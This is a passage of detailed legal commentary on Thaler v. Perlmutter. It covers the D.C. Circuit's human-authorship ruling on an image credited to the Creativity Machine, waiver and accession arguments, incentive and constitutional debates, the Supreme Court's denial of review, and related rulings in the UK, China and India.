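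In Part IV, where she explained the ruling, Judge Millett relied on a flaw in Thaler's opening brief. Howell had ruled against him on this point, so the brief had to explain why she was wrong. Millett found "only a single sentence" on the subject, in which his lawyers wrote that Howell's conclusion was "based on a misunderstanding of the record below". Millett called this a "bare and conclusory assertion" and held that it did not preserve the argument.

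Under the reasoning in Part IV, the panel left Howell's finding in place without deciding whether it was correct. The introduction is probably a loose summary of her ruling, although it reads as though the panel had reviewed the agency record and agreed with her. The D.C. Circuit therefore did not decide whether an applicant who tells the Office "I programmed and used the system" has said enough to raise a claim of authorship.

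Thaler contested the point in his reply brief. Law360 reported that he objected to "mischaracterizations" of the record, mainly the assertion that he had conceded the machine's autonomy and so could not be the direct author. Appeals courts generally disregard arguments that first appear in a reply, because the other side, here the government, has already filed its brief and has no further chance to answer in writing.

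The panel's description of the opening brief was a little harsh. After the sentence Judge Millett quoted, Abbott and Lamoureux discussed the record for more than a page. They quoted the passage about the user and programmer and argued that the Office had always known that Thaler created and operated the machine. They added that "autonomous" does not mean that an AI system is "magical or intergalactic", only that it can do something that would otherwise require thought.

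This was an argument that Howell had misread the record. But they cited no authority there on what counts as raising a claim before an agency, and they didn't explain how a passage about ownership would have alerted the Office to a claim of authorship. The panel could have discussed the whole passage and still found the argument inadequate.

### The word "traditional"

Thaler's best reply came in his last brief to the Supreme Court. The government had written that he told the Copyright Office the picture involved no "creative contribution from a human actor". Abbott answered that those were the Office's words and that Thaler had denied only "traditional human authorship". Abbott was right about the wording. The phrase comes from the Review Board's 2022 decision, which said it was relying on Thaler's "representation" that AI had made the picture without any such contribution. Judge Millett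 quoted the Board, and the government then quoted her opinion as evidence of what Thaler had said.

The difference could matter because someone might regard writing the program, or choosing its training data, as an untraditional creative contribution. Howell's wording was less accurate than the Board's. She wrote that Thaler had presented himself as having "played no role in using the AI to generate the work", although both of his requests described him as the AI's user. The government's statement that he "expressly disavowed any participation" was also too strong.

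But Thaler's lawyers had repeated the Board's paraphrase without objection in both the complaint and the October 2025 petition, which they filed four months before Abbott rejected the paraphrase. In the complaint, they added that there was "no issue of human author involvement". The paraphrase also fits the rest of Thaler's own sentence, in which he said that an AI had generated the picture autonomously.

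Abbott also argued that the Office had to consider the reconsideration requests together with the form. That is fair, but even together they did not describe a creative contribution. The "user" of an image-making program might write detailed instructions or only press a button, and Thaler never told the Office which he had done. The Board therefore had nothing specific to assess, although it did exaggerate his admission.

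### Owning the machine and owning the picture

Thaler's comparison with a tree and its fruit relied on the property doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a thing generally owns what it produces. This argument did not require Thaler to be the author. Abbott and Lamoureux gave other examples, including a cow's calf, interest on money and the new land that a river deposits along its bank. They also quoted a ruling attributed to a sixth-century Irish king, "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy". They argued that Thaler would have owned a physical painting produced by the machine, and that he should own the copyright for the same reason.

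The U.S. Department of Justice answered with § 202 of the Copyright Act, which separates owning a copyright from owning a "material object in which the work is embodied". Someone who buys a painting generally can't sell prints of it, because buying the canvas does not transfer the copyright. Likewise, Thaler might own any physical copies that his machine produced without owning a copyright in the image.

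This answers the comparison with a physical painting, but it answers the general accession argument less fully. Section 202 concerns the objects that carry a work, whereas Thaler relied on owning the machine that made it. His example of earned interest also shows that accession can apply to intangible property.

Howell's main objection to the employee theory applies here too. She wrote that property doctrines cannot operate "where no property right exists to transfer in the first instance". Accession can determine who owns a calf, which exists whether or not the law gives it an owner, but it can't create a copyright.

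Accession would also be a poor general rule for copyright. Someone who takes photographs with a borrowed camera is the author of those photographs, and the camera's owner gets no copyright in them. Abbott could limit the doctrine to works without a human author, but the dispute was over whether those works are eligible for copyright.

As an alternative, Thaler's lawyers relied on first possession, the rule that whoever first takes an unowned thing becomes its owner. Their examples included a dispute over a hunted fox. But unlike a fox, which only one hunter can carry off, a picture can be copied by any number of people. If Thaler's picture has no copyright, possessing the first copy gives him no right to stop others from making more.

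The government also told the Supreme Court that the lower courts had found the accession argument unpreserved. That is doubtful, since in both reconsideration requests Abbott had cited the principle that owners of "chattel (including machines)" can exploit their property, and Howell rejected the argument because there was no copyright to transfer, not because it came late.

Judge Millett's citations may explain the confusion. She cited pages 42 to 51 of the opening brief for the claim that Thaler was the author because he made and used the machine, but those pages are mostly about accession and first possession. The argument for direct authorship is on pages 56 to 58. She did not discuss accession separately, but her main holding rules it out, because a picture with no human author has no copyright for anyone to own.

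### Why Thaler named the machine

Thaler and his lawyers chose this framing deliberately. In the petition, Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan explained that Thaler had applied on the basis that he had not carried out the traditional elements of authorship himself, which allowed the Supreme Court to consider the issue "without complex factual disputes" about how much the person and the machine had each contributed. If Thaler had claimed to have directed the machine, the Office might have treated it as his tool and decided the application on the details of what he did. He would then have had no ruling on whether a work without a traditional human author can be copyrighted.

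His lawyers also presented the choice as a matter of honesty. In the opening appeal brief, they described the case as unusual for Thaler's "transparency and candor".

The framing suited a test case better than it suited an applicant who wanted a copyright. Abbott needed a picture that no person had authored in the traditional sense to raise the question of whether a machine can be an author, but he also needed evidence that Thaler was the author in case the courts ruled against machines. Lawyers often argue inconsistent alternatives, but a court confined to an agency's record needs facts in that record to support each one. Thaler had given the Office the facts for the first argument and very few for the second, so Howell described the case as presenting a single legal question "by design".

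### An application in Thaler's own name

If Thaler had named himself as author in 2018 and disclosed that he had used the Creativity Machine, the Office could not have refused registration because the listed author was a machine. It would have had to consider whether he had contributed enough creatively to be the author, as it now does for people who use AI. If it had still refused, a court could have reviewed that decision on a record of what he did, without deciding whether "author" can include a machine.

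Thaler probably would not have won on the evidence he gave the Office. Programming a machine does not by itself make someone the author of its output, just as the developers of a word processor are not the authors of the letters people write with it. Training the machine might have been a better basis for his claim if he had selected material to produce a particular kind of image, but he gave the Office no evidence that he had. Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, acknowledged that other people whose AI images the Office had refused to protect were involved to a degree "far beyond the involvement in the present case".

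The waiver rulings concern only this application, so they would not obviously prevent Thaler from filing a new one that names him as the author. He would still have to explain why he repeatedly told the Office that the machine made the picture autonomously.

One phrase in the D.C. Circuit's opinion seems to favour such an application. Judge Millett wrote that the author of a work made with AI must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence" rather than the machine. Read out of context, this could mean that anyone who creates, operates or uses an AI system is the author of whatever it produces.

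The rest of the opinion on Justia rules that reading out. Four pages later, Judge Millett declined to decide whether creating and using the machine made Thaler the author. She would have had no reason to leave that question open if she had already answered it. Soon after the phrase, she also noted that the Office had rejected some applications that named a human author, and she called disagreements over how much AI had contributed "neither here nor there" in this case.

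The phrase would also work badly as a test. One company may create a commercial image generator, another may operate it, and a subscriber may use it to make a picture. All three would qualify, and the phrase provides no way to choose among them.

The phrase reads more naturally as a list of possible authors that doesn't settle what they must do to qualify. It is also dictum, because Thaler's application named only the machine and the court did not need to say which humans could be authors. Applicants can still cite the phrase against an examiner who treats any use of AI as disqualifying, but they will have to show that they contributed something creative to the work.

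## Incentives, future machines and the Constitution

In Thaler's petition from Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan, Abbott also argued that without copyright, anyone could use AI-generated works for free, so people would lose the financial reason to make and publish them. He predicted that investors would put less money into creative AI, that AI development would suffer in other industries too, and that refusing copyright would have a "chilling effect" on anyone considering using AI creatively.

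This is the usual economic case for copyright, applied to a new kind of work. Near the start of her opinion, Judge Millett quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that copyright exists "to encourage the production of works that others might reproduce more cheaply". Suppose a studio spends $200,000 on a short film that a rival can copy for a few dollars. The rival can undercut the studio, and a studio that expects this may never make the film. Copyright lets the studio charge enough to recover its costs, but viewers pay more and other artists can't freely reuse the film. On this theory, extending copyright to a new kind of work is worthwhile only if it brings the public enough works that people would not otherwise have made or released.

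### Whether the public would gain

Judge Millett began her reply with the principle that copyright is meant primarily to benefit the public, not to reward the owner. She quoted *Fox Film Corp. v. Doyal* (1932), which describes the purpose of copyright as "the general benefits derived by the public from the labors of authors". Abbott agrees with this principle, so it doesn't refute Thaler's argument. He quoted the same sentence in the petition and wrote that protecting human authors "is not the purpose of the Act". The principle would defeat a claim that Thaler deserved a copyright as a reward for building the machine, but Abbott argued that the public would get more works.

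Judge Millett then wrote that Thaler had not explained how the rule would lead to less original work, since machines "do not respond to economic incentives". Judge Howell had made a similar point in 2023. The point holds for the Creativity Machine, which would have produced the same picture whether or not anyone could own it. But Thaler's lawyers were worried about the people who build and operate such machines, as Judge Millett acknowledged in her next sentence. She answered that the rule "still incentivizes humans like Dr. Thaler to create" and to seek rights in works they make with AI's help.

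That answer covers some users better than others. An illustrator who generates a rough background and paints over it can still expect a copyright in the painting. Someone who leaves a program running overnight and publishes the results gets nothing from the rule, and Abbott's argument concerned such users. How many users fall into each group depends on how much a person must contribute to be an author, which the panel declined to decide.

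The Kluwer post expects the requirement to have a "thin" practical effect because, in its reading, the court would name whoever used the AI as the author. If so, Thaler's worry about incentives is mostly unfounded, but the human-authorship requirement also has little effect. If the Copyright Office and the courts demand a substantial human contribution, the requirement matters more and Thaler's worry is better founded. Judge Millett's reassurance is therefore hard to assess without knowing how much human contribution they will require.

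The U.S. Department of Justice said in its Supreme Court brief that the Copyright Office registered "hundreds of works that incorporate AI-generated material" between March 2023 and January 2025. Using AI therefore does not disqualify an applicant, but the figure doesn't measure how many people gave up on a project, or never applied, because they expected a refusal.

### Developers, publishers and falling costs

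The effect on developers is less direct. A company that builds an image generator can charge for access to it, and copyright can protect the program's code even if it doesn't protect the pictures. But customers might pay less if they can't stop rivals from copying the output. An advertising agency that wants exclusive rights in a campaign has a reason to hire an illustrator instead.

Abbott's own evidence suggests that this effect has been modest. He wrote that making AI-generated works had become "a mainstream activity" between Thaler's application in 2018 and the petition in 2025, and he listed Photoshop, Canva and Midjourney among the products that offer it. The Office required a human author throughout that period. The market might have grown faster under a different rule, and many users have probably never heard of the current one. But the petition's figures and examples don't support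 his claim that the rule eliminates "any incentive whatsoever".

He also cited the law professor Dan Burk's prediction that generative AI will increase the number of creative works by making them faster and cheaper to produce. Abbott added that this depends on copyright protecting the works. Yet lower costs weaken the economic case for protection. If a picture costs a few cents to generate, its maker has little to recover, and people will make plenty of pictures without copyright. The case is stronger for an expensive project, such as a film that takes months of computing and thousands of rejected scenes. But the people who choose and arrange the film's scenes may well be its authors already.

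Abbott had a better argument that Judge Millett did not address. Copyright is also supposed to encourage people to distribute works, and he cited *Golan v. Holder* (2012) for this. Although a machine needs no encouragement to make a picture, its owner may need some to publish it. Without copyright, Thaler could keep a good picture on his hard drive, where nobody benefits from it. But once a work is published, it can also spread more easily without copyright because anyone may print it, as publishers still do with Shakespeare. Thaler's lawyers gave the courts no evidence about which effect is larger.

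Scholars disagree on these questions. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues supported Thaler in both the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court. The government replied in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellees* (2024) that their first brief wrongly assumed that "copyright will never be granted to the creations of artificial intelligence", and that the Copyright Office decides case by case. The Kluwer post welcomes the ruling but objects to its economic reasoning, finding it odd that Judge Millett dismissed the idea of copyright as a "special reward" for authors and then placed authors "at the center of the Copyright Act".

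The criticism has some force. If copyright exists only to increase the supply of works, the only reason to exclude machines is that they don't need an incentive, and a machine that did need one would have as good a claim to copyright as a person.

### Star Trek's Data

Judge Millett wrote that people might one day produce "creative non-humans capable of responding to economic incentives" and gave the example of Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In a 1992 episode, Data recites a poem to his cat that begins with the animal's scientific name. Millett joked that Data might be worse at poetry than ChatGPT, but noted that his intelligence is comparable to a human's. She wrote that there will be "time enough for Congress and the Copyright Office" to deal with machines like him if they arrive.

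The passage is dictum and creates no exception for advanced machines. Data is not human, so under the panel's reading of the 1976 Act he could not be an author, however well he wrote. Judge Millett conceded only that one of her answers to Thaler's policy argument might no longer hold.

Including the Copyright Office was a little odd, because the Office can study the question and advise Congress but, on the panel's reading, can't change what "author" means.

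The opinion also doesn't explain what would count as responding to an incentive. A company could instruct an AI agent to earn as much as possible, and the agent might then produce more pictures if copyright made them more profitable. The incentive there works through the company, which gave the instruction and keeps the money. Data seems different because he has projects of his own, such as the poem.

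AI systems have become much more capable since the ruling. Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a paper on the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old mathematical question, with a formal proof that passed three computer checkers. Anthropic credited the paper to an internal version of its model Claude, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

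Academic bylines like this one give credit and identify who answers for the work, but they don't claim copyright, and their conventions vary. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) describes a mathematics paper that lists only the company OpenAI as its author, and reports that most publishers refuse to list AI tools because the tools "cannot take responsibility". Copyright in the Claude paper would depend on whether a person wrote any of its text. Anthropic's researchers improved the presentation, so they may have authored the wording they supplied. Copyright doesn't cover discoveries, so nobody can own the theorem.

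Improvements in machines' abilities weaken parts of the court's reasoning. CONTU's description of the computer as an inert instrument is harder to accept now than in 1978, and people may come to doubt Judge Millett's statement that machines "lack minds". But most of the statutory provisions she relied on concern a person's life and legal status, and a machine does not gain a widow, a domicile or the legal capacity to own property by becoming more capable.

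### Leaving the question to Congress

Finally, Judge Millett answered that even if the rule did reduce the supply of original work, Thaler should take that problem to Congress. She wrote that copyright had expanded to cover photographs, sound recordings and computer programs "at Congress's direction", not because courts had given settled terms new meanings.

Abbott quoted the House report on the 1976 Act, which divides new kinds of work into two groups. Photographs, sound recordings and films needed legislation. Electronic music, filmstrips and computer programs could be regarded as extensions of what Congress already meant to protect, so they qualified "without the need of new legislation". Courts and the Copyright Office have therefore sometimes applied existing statutory language to new technology. However, the report's examples are all new kinds of work, whereas Thaler was asking the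 law to recognize a new kind of author.

Both sides quoted *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television* (1968). Abbott relied on the Supreme Court's remark that judges must read old copyright language "in the light of drastic technological change". Judge Millett cited a later page to support her point that accommodating new technology is Congress's job. The outcome supports her point better. The Supreme Court ruled against the copyright owner, holding that cable-television systems did not "perform" the programs they relayed, and Congress changed the rule in 1976.

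She added that Congress and the Copyright Office were already studying AI, though not all of her examples concern authorship. She cited a July 2024 report in which the Office recommended letting people sue over deepfakes of themselves, and a January 2025 report in which it advised against changing the law on AI-generated works. Her opinion cites no bill that would allow a machine to be an author.

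### "Authors" in the Constitution

Sending Thaler to Congress assumes that Congress has the power to help him. The Constitution lets it promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by giving exclusive rights "for limited Times to Authors and Inventors". If "Authors" means human beings, Congress could not use this clause to make the Creativity Machine an author, however persuasive the economic case became. If the word has a broader meaning, Congress could do so by ordinary statute.

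At the Copyright Office, Thaler had made a different constitutional argument, that the Constitution forbids a human-authorship requirement. According to the government's 2024 brief, he didn't press this as a separate claim in court and used the clause's general aims only to support his reading of the Act. The claim would have been hard to win, because the clause gives Congress a power without requiring it to use all of it, and the Federal Circuit had rejected the same argument in his patent case.

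Judge Millett described the Office as arguing that the Constitution itself requires human authors. Where the 2024 brief directly addresses Congress's powers, it argues more cautiously that Congress was "well within its scope of constitutional authority to limit authorship to human beings", a claim that would allow Congress to exclude machines without requiring it to.

The case for the stronger claim rests on Supreme Court decisions that the government's lawyers discussed. In *Sarony*, the justices described copyright as a man's right to "the production of his own genius or intellect" while interpreting the word "Authors" in the Constitution. In the *Trade-Mark Cases* (1879), they struck down a federal trademark law partly because trademarks need not come from "the creative powers of the mind". That decision shows that the clause limits Congress and that the limit has something to do with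 mental creation. *Feist* also supports this view, since it made originality a constitutional requirement.

Those older cases favour a human author, but none involved a claim that a machine was an author, so the justices had no reason to consider the possibility. The Supreme Court has also read the clause broadly. In *Goldstein v. California* (1973), it said "Authors" and "Writings" should be read "with the reach necessary to reflect the broad scope of constitutional principles". Abbott used this passage to argue for a broad reading of the Copyright Act, but it is more useful on the constitutional question. A lawyer defending a future statute could argue that the meaning of "Authors" should expand, as the meaning of "Writings" did to include photographs. An opponent would reply that a photograph still records a person's idea, whereas the Creativity Machine's picture, on Thaler's account,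 does not.

Because the Act already required a human author, the panel did not decide whether the Constitution does too. Judge Millett followed a principle that John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, had stated as a D.C. Circuit judge in 2004: when a court need not decide more, "it is necessary not to decide more". The practical reason for this restraint is that Congress can amend a statute if judges misread it or circumstances change, while a mistaken reading of the Constitution lasts until the courts overrule it or the country adopts an amendment.

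Two groups connected with the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly thought the restraint was misplaced. Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and Eagle Forum Education & Legal Defense Fund told the Supreme Court in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that the panel had "punted", and that its remarks about Congress implied that a statute could extend copyright to machines. They wanted the Court to hear Thaler's case but didn't necessarily support his position, because they worried that AI-owned copyrights would crowd out human authors. They also warned that companies could use automatically generated works to file large numbers of infringement suits. In their view, a novelist deciding on a career now can't rule out Congress changing the rules in five years.

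That uncertainty is real, but a ruling would have had to address a law that Congress hasn't passed and whose provisions nobody knows. Those provisions could matter a great deal, since a fixed copyright term, for example, would answer the government's objection that a machine's copyright would never expire.

Congress could also follow the British model and name the person who arranged for the work to be created as its author, rather than the machine. This would remove the objection that the author isn't human, but it might not remove the constitutional doubt. If "Authors" in the Constitution means people who originate something, a person who only pressed a button may not qualify either. The work-for-hire rule is only a partial precedent for this, because a human employee or contractor still creates the work.

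A third possibility is for Congress to create a new right outside copyright under its power to regulate commerce, which it used to rebuild federal trademark law after the *Trade-Mark Cases*. The new right could give the owners of AI systems a few years of protection against direct copying without calling anyone an author. Opponents would probably argue that Congress was using one power to evade the limits on another.

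## The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case

After Thaler lost in the D.C. Circuit, his only remaining appeal was to the Supreme Court, which chooses the cases it hears. A losing party asks the Court to review a lower court's decision by petitioning for certiorari, and at least four of the nine justices must vote to grant the petition. The justices turn down nearly all of the several thousand petitions they receive each year, so showing that the lower court made a mistake isn't enough. They look mainly for a disagreement between federal appeals courts, a conflict with one of their own decisions, or a legal question important enough for them to settle.

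### From petition to denial

Abbott filed the petition on 9 October 2025, the last day of an extension that Chief Justice Roberts had granted. According to the docket on SCOTUSblog, the government waived its right to respond on 28 October, as it often does when its lawyers expect the Court to deny a petition anyway.

Two days later Thaler's lawyers asked the Court to postpone its decision. Their letter, *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), cited two other disputes, *Blanche v. Perlmutter* and *Trump v. Slaughter*. Both concerned the president's power to dismiss officials, and the official in the first was Perlmutter. The government later replied that neither case could affect a refusal the Review Board had issued in February 2022, years before either dispute began. That seems right, since neither dispute concerned the meaning of "author".

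The justices were due to discuss the petition in private on 12 December, but on 26 November the Court asked the government for a response after all. A single justice can prompt such a request, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. Supreme Court could take up its first AI case* (2026). The Court had made no such request in Thaler's patent case, and the blog now called his chances of a hearing "very high". That estimate was too confident, because the request showed only that at least one justice wanted the government's answer.

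The answer took another two months. Solicitor General Sauer (2025), who represents the government in the Supreme Court, asked for extra time because his lawyers were busy with earlier cases. The government filed its brief in opposition on 23 January 2026, and Abbott replied on 9 February. The justices considered the petition at their conference on 27 February and denied it on 2 March. The order was unsigned and gave no reasons, and no justice publicly dissented, according to *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI* (Vadum, 2026). Justices don't have to record their votes on petitions, so some may still have wanted to hear the case.

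### Two versions of the question

Each side's brief begins with a "question presented". The petitioner's version matters most, because the Court normally decides only the question it has agreed to hear, but the opposing side can offer its own wording to make the case look less worth taking. The two versions differ in nearly every part:

| | Thaler's question | The government's question |
|---|---|---|
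| Subject | Works "outputted by an AI system" | One claim to copyright in one image |
| The human part | No "direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" | "no human author had been identified" |
| What the Court would decide | Whether such works can be copyrighted | Whether the D.C. Circuit correctly upheld the refusal |

The words "direct, traditional" made Thaler's question much broader than his application. A person who gives instructions to an image generator may be contributing indirectly or in an untraditional way, so the question could cover millions of people who had never claimed that a machine was an author. Abbott said he had taken the language from the Copyright Office's test, in which the Office considers who produced the "traditional elements of authorship". The question also does not mention machines as authors or the entry on Thaler's form.

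The government's question depends on that entry. If the Act requires a human author and the applicant names none, the Office was obviously right to refuse, and the answer affects hardly anyone else. The government's wording is closer to what the D.C. Circuit decided, but it assumes part of the answer. An applicant has to identify a human author only if the Act requires one, and Thaler disputed that it does.

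The people and groups who wanted the Court to take the case disagreed about what Thaler's question meant. In the petition from Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan, Abbott restated it as whether the "AI owner/user/developer" owns what the AI creates. Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and Eagle Forum praised the question's "remarkable clarity" and took it to be about the Constitution. Bishop (2026), in *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae*, thought the real question was when people own what they make with generative software. A justice interested in one of these questions could not be sure the case would answer it.

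### No disagreement between the appeals courts

In its brief in opposition, the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that no appeals court had reached the result Thaler wanted. Abbott replied that Thaler's was the first lawsuit over a refusal to register a work because of AI, so other circuits had not yet had an opportunity to disagree.

Abbott explained why there was no conflict among the appeals courts, but he did not show why the Court should act without one. The justices usually prefer to let several appeals courts work through a new problem, because later opinions may expose weaknesses in the first. The Schlafly groups weakened Abbott's argument by predicting that other circuits would "inevitably" issue rulings whose reasoning was at odds with the D.C. Circuit's. If they were right, the Court would soon have the conflict it normally waits for and more than one opinion to compare.

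Abbott wrote in the petition that if the Court refused this case and later rejected the Copyright Office's test in another one, "it will be too late", because the Office would already have damaged AI development during critical years. The government replied that he vastly overstated the importance of the case, since the Office does register works whose human authors used AI.

A delay would do less irreversible harm than Abbott suggested, because copyright doesn't depend on registration. If the Supreme Court later decided that the Act protects such works, it would be interpreting what the Act had always meant, so a picture generated in 2026 would have been under copyright since 2026. Its owner could then register it and sue recent infringers. The owner could not recover for old infringements, since the Act gives three years to sue, and people could not go back and make investments they had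 decided against.

### A clean case or a narrow one

Both sides agreed that the record was simple. Abbott called the case an "ideal vehicle", a lawyers' term for a case that lets a court decide a legal question without obstacles. He had framed Thaler's application to avoid factual disputes.

The government cited the same simplicity as a reason not to hear the case. Its lawyers argued that because Thaler had told the Copyright Office the machine worked autonomously, the only question was whether a machine can be an author. A decision would not settle how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI, which is what most users of these systems need to know.

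In his reply, Abbott tried to broaden the case. He said that the Office had refused images with far more human involvement under the same policy, and that a ruling for Thaler would guide "countless other works". He also said the justices could consider Thaler's "non-traditional and indirect creative contributions". That weakened his claim that the case was straightforward, because the Court would have had to deal with the lower courts' waiver rulings before weighing those contributions. Abbott also accused the government of misstating the record, even though he promised in the same brief that the facts were clear.

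### *Star Athletica* and "policing" methods of creation

Abbott claimed early in the petition that there was a conflict with the Supreme Court's own decisions. He accused the Copyright Office of "policing" how people make things, which he said the Court had already forbidden in *Star Athletica*.

In that case, Varsity Brands sued a competitor for copying its registered designs for cheerleading uniforms, which consisted of stripes, chevrons and similar shapes. Clothing is a useful article, and copyright protects the decoration on a useful article only if the decoration can be separated from the useful part. Under the Court's two-step test, a judge asks first whether people can perceive the decoration as a work of art separate from the article, and then whether it would qualify for copyright on its own, for example on a canvas. The designer's methods and reasons don't matter, because the inquiry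 is limited to "how the article and feature are perceived".

Abbott reasoned that once the stripes are imagined on a canvas, they are ordinary two-dimensional art. He argued that if judges may not ask how somebody designed the stripes, they should not ask how Thaler's picture came about. He also cited Justice Holmes's warning in *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903) that lawyers make poor judges of the worth of pictures.

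The government was right to answer that *Star Athletica* has no bearing on who can be an author. It could have added that a rule limiting judges to the finished work would undo the originality requirement, which Abbott relied on elsewhere. Suppose two photographers independently take identical-looking pictures of the same sunset, and a third person copies one of them. Each photographer has a copyright in their own picture and the copier has none, but no judge could tell the three pictures apart by looking. In his reply, Abbott also cited *Sarony* as forbidding any inquiry into the means of production, although the justices in that case relied on how the photographer made his portrait of Oscar Wilde. Holmes's warning doesn't help Abbott much either, because the Office never said Thaler's picture was bad.

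Abbott also complained that the Office has never defined the "traditional elements of authorship" in its test, and that it adopted the test without first publishing a proposed rule and taking public comments. This may well frustrate applicants, but it would not have saved Thaler's application, because the D.C. Circuit found the human-authorship requirement in the Act and did not rely on the Office's test.

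### Copyright in other countries

Abbott told the justices that U.S. law already conflicted with the law in countries such as the United Kingdom and China that "allow copyright protection for AI-generated works". He argued that this put Americans at a competitive disadvantage. A conflict with foreign law isn't the sort that the Supreme Court exists to resolve, and the difference between U.S. law and the law in those countries has narrowed since he wrote.

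The British government would now prefer to drop the provision on computer-generated works that he cited, section 9(3) of the 1988 Act. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 18 March, sixteen days after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post on the IPKat blog, ministers will keep the provision under review "with a preference to remove" it. *A masterclass in can-kicking*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes this as support for abolition, and *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, from the law firm RPC, calls removal likely. The provision remains law unless Parliament changes it.

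The IPKat post also mentions the British report's observation that the United States and China both invest far more in AI than the United Kingdom does, although neither has a provision specifically protecting AI-generated works. This is awkward for Abbott because, although investment depends on many other things, the comparison hardly suggests that the American rule drives it away.

Chinese courts have decided cases both ways. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues described *Li v. Liu* (2023), in which the Beijing Internet Court protected an image because the person who wrote the prompts had contributed enough intellectual and creative effort, and a similar ruling from a court in Changshu in March 2025. In a footnote, they cited a Chinese ruling, reported in September 2025, against someone whose creative input was too small. All three decisions depended on what a person had contributed, and Chinese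 law, by the professors' account, requires human authorship. These courts may require less human contribution than the Copyright Office does, but their rulings don't support an application that credits everything to a machine.

India's Copyright Office has since rejected Thaler's application to register the same picture. He applied in May 2022, naming the author as DABUS rather than the Creativity Machine. In April 2026 the Delhi High Court told the office to decide within eight weeks, according to Bar and Bench's *Can AI artwork get copyright*. The rejection, *Copyright Office Order* (2026), is dated 31 August.

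Indian law gives authorship of a computer-generated work to "the person who causes the work to be created". The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, held that DABUS is not a person of any kind recognised by law and can't be listed as an author. But he found that the picture was original enough for copyright and that Thaler was the person who had caused it to be created. According to Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, Pandit reasoned that Thaler, not the machine itself, had designed it, chosen its training method and supplied its inputs.

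Thaler could therefore have obtained the ruling of authorship that he failed to get in Washington. At a hearing in June, Pandit offered to let him enter his own name as the author, but he declined. Abbott (2026), in *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works*, blamed the office's refusal on "a separate procedural issue" and wrote that his side had proposed naming Thaler. According to Pandit's order, Thaler would accept authorship only if the register also recognised DABUS as the generator. Abbott said that an appeal was planned.

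In the Indian case, Thaler also gave a description of what he had done, which the American courts never saw and the Copyright Office had not received in more than three years of handling his application. He said that the machine's visual training material consisted of photographs he had taken himself. It was also trained on thesaurus entries, English sentences and short descriptions he had written to connect words with images. He used no text prompt and did not intervene while the machine generated the picture. An American examiner might still decide that his work was too remote from the finished image to count as authorship.

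### The friend-of-the-court briefs

The Court accepted two amicus briefs, both formally supporting Thaler, and nobody filed one supporting the government. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues, who wanted AI systems treated like employees, mostly argued from economics. They wrote that copyright industries contributed $3.37 trillion to the American economy in 2023, and that refusing copyright would fall hardest on small businesses, individual creators and people with disabilities who rely on AI. But those industries grew up under the human-authorship requirement, so their size is little evidence that keeping it would hurt the economy.

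They also argued that an AI can be an author if it does "the lion's share" of the creative work. The phrase comes from cases about whether the copyright in a computer program extends to the program's output. If it does, the owner of the program's copyright also owns the output. This might have helped Thaler as a programmer, but it does not make the program an author. The brief also cited an Arkansas statute that gives people ownership of what they generate with AI. But a state can't grant copyright, and federal law overrides equivalent state rights in works the Copyright Act covers.

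The Schlafly groups mainly asked for a ruling on the Constitution, but they also made an argument about free speech. They argued that fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depends on the author's implied consent, which a machine cannot give. But the Act makes fair use a limit on every copyright, and people can rely on it even when the author objects.

Bishop's brief never became part of the case. The clerk did not accept it in January. Bishop drafted a late *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Professor Lea Bishop* (2026), but the docket lists her submission on 8 March, six days after the Court denied review. She had dismissed machine authorship in one sentence ("No machine has ever requested recognition as an author") and concentrated on the Copyright Office's former "rule of doubt". Under that rule, the Office registered a claim when a court might reasonably uphold it and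 left the hard questions to judges. Bishop wanted the Office to return to this practice, which would help applicants who name themselves as authors because they could go to court with a certificate instead of a refusal. Thaler would have gained little from it, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves no reasonable doubt about an application that lists only a machine as the author.

### What the denial did

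The denial ended the case. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Denies Petition on Copyright Authorship by AI* notes that Thaler's application stays refused and that he has no further appeal. But the denial is not a decision about copyright law. The justices gave no reasons, so they may have agreed with Judge Millett, thought the record too thin, or wanted to hear from other appeals courts first. A later Supreme Court could take up the same question and decide it either way without overruling anything.

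The Supreme Court therefore did not rule on whether AI art can be copyrighted, though people often report that it ruled against it. It left in place the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which denies copyright only to works with no human author and does not deny it to people merely because they used AI.

The holding binds only courts within the D.C. Circuit, though judges elsewhere may choose to follow it. The Schlafly groups concluded that the ruling is enforceable in the District of Columbia while the 50 states remain under "a cloud of unease". They are right about precedent but understate the practical effect, because the Copyright Office handles applications from the whole country and had been applying the same rule everywhere long before Thaler sued. The question can still come up outside Washington if a defendant in an infringement suit argues that the work has no human author, or if a rejected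 applicant sues the Office in a local court, as the plaintiff in *Allen v. Perlmutter* did in Colorado in 2024.

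## People who claim images made with AI: Zarya of the Dawn and Théâtre D'opéra Spatial

Judge Millett called "line-drawing disagreements" over how much AI had contributed to a person's work "neither here nor there", because Thaler's form listed only the Creativity Machine as the author, and it is "undeniably a machine". The title of *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article for lawyers, refers to the question she left undecided.

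An examiner could decide Thaler's application by reading the author box, where he had listed a machine. When an applicant lists a person, the examiner has to compare the finished work with what that person did. The D.C. Circuit gave no guidance on how to make that comparison.

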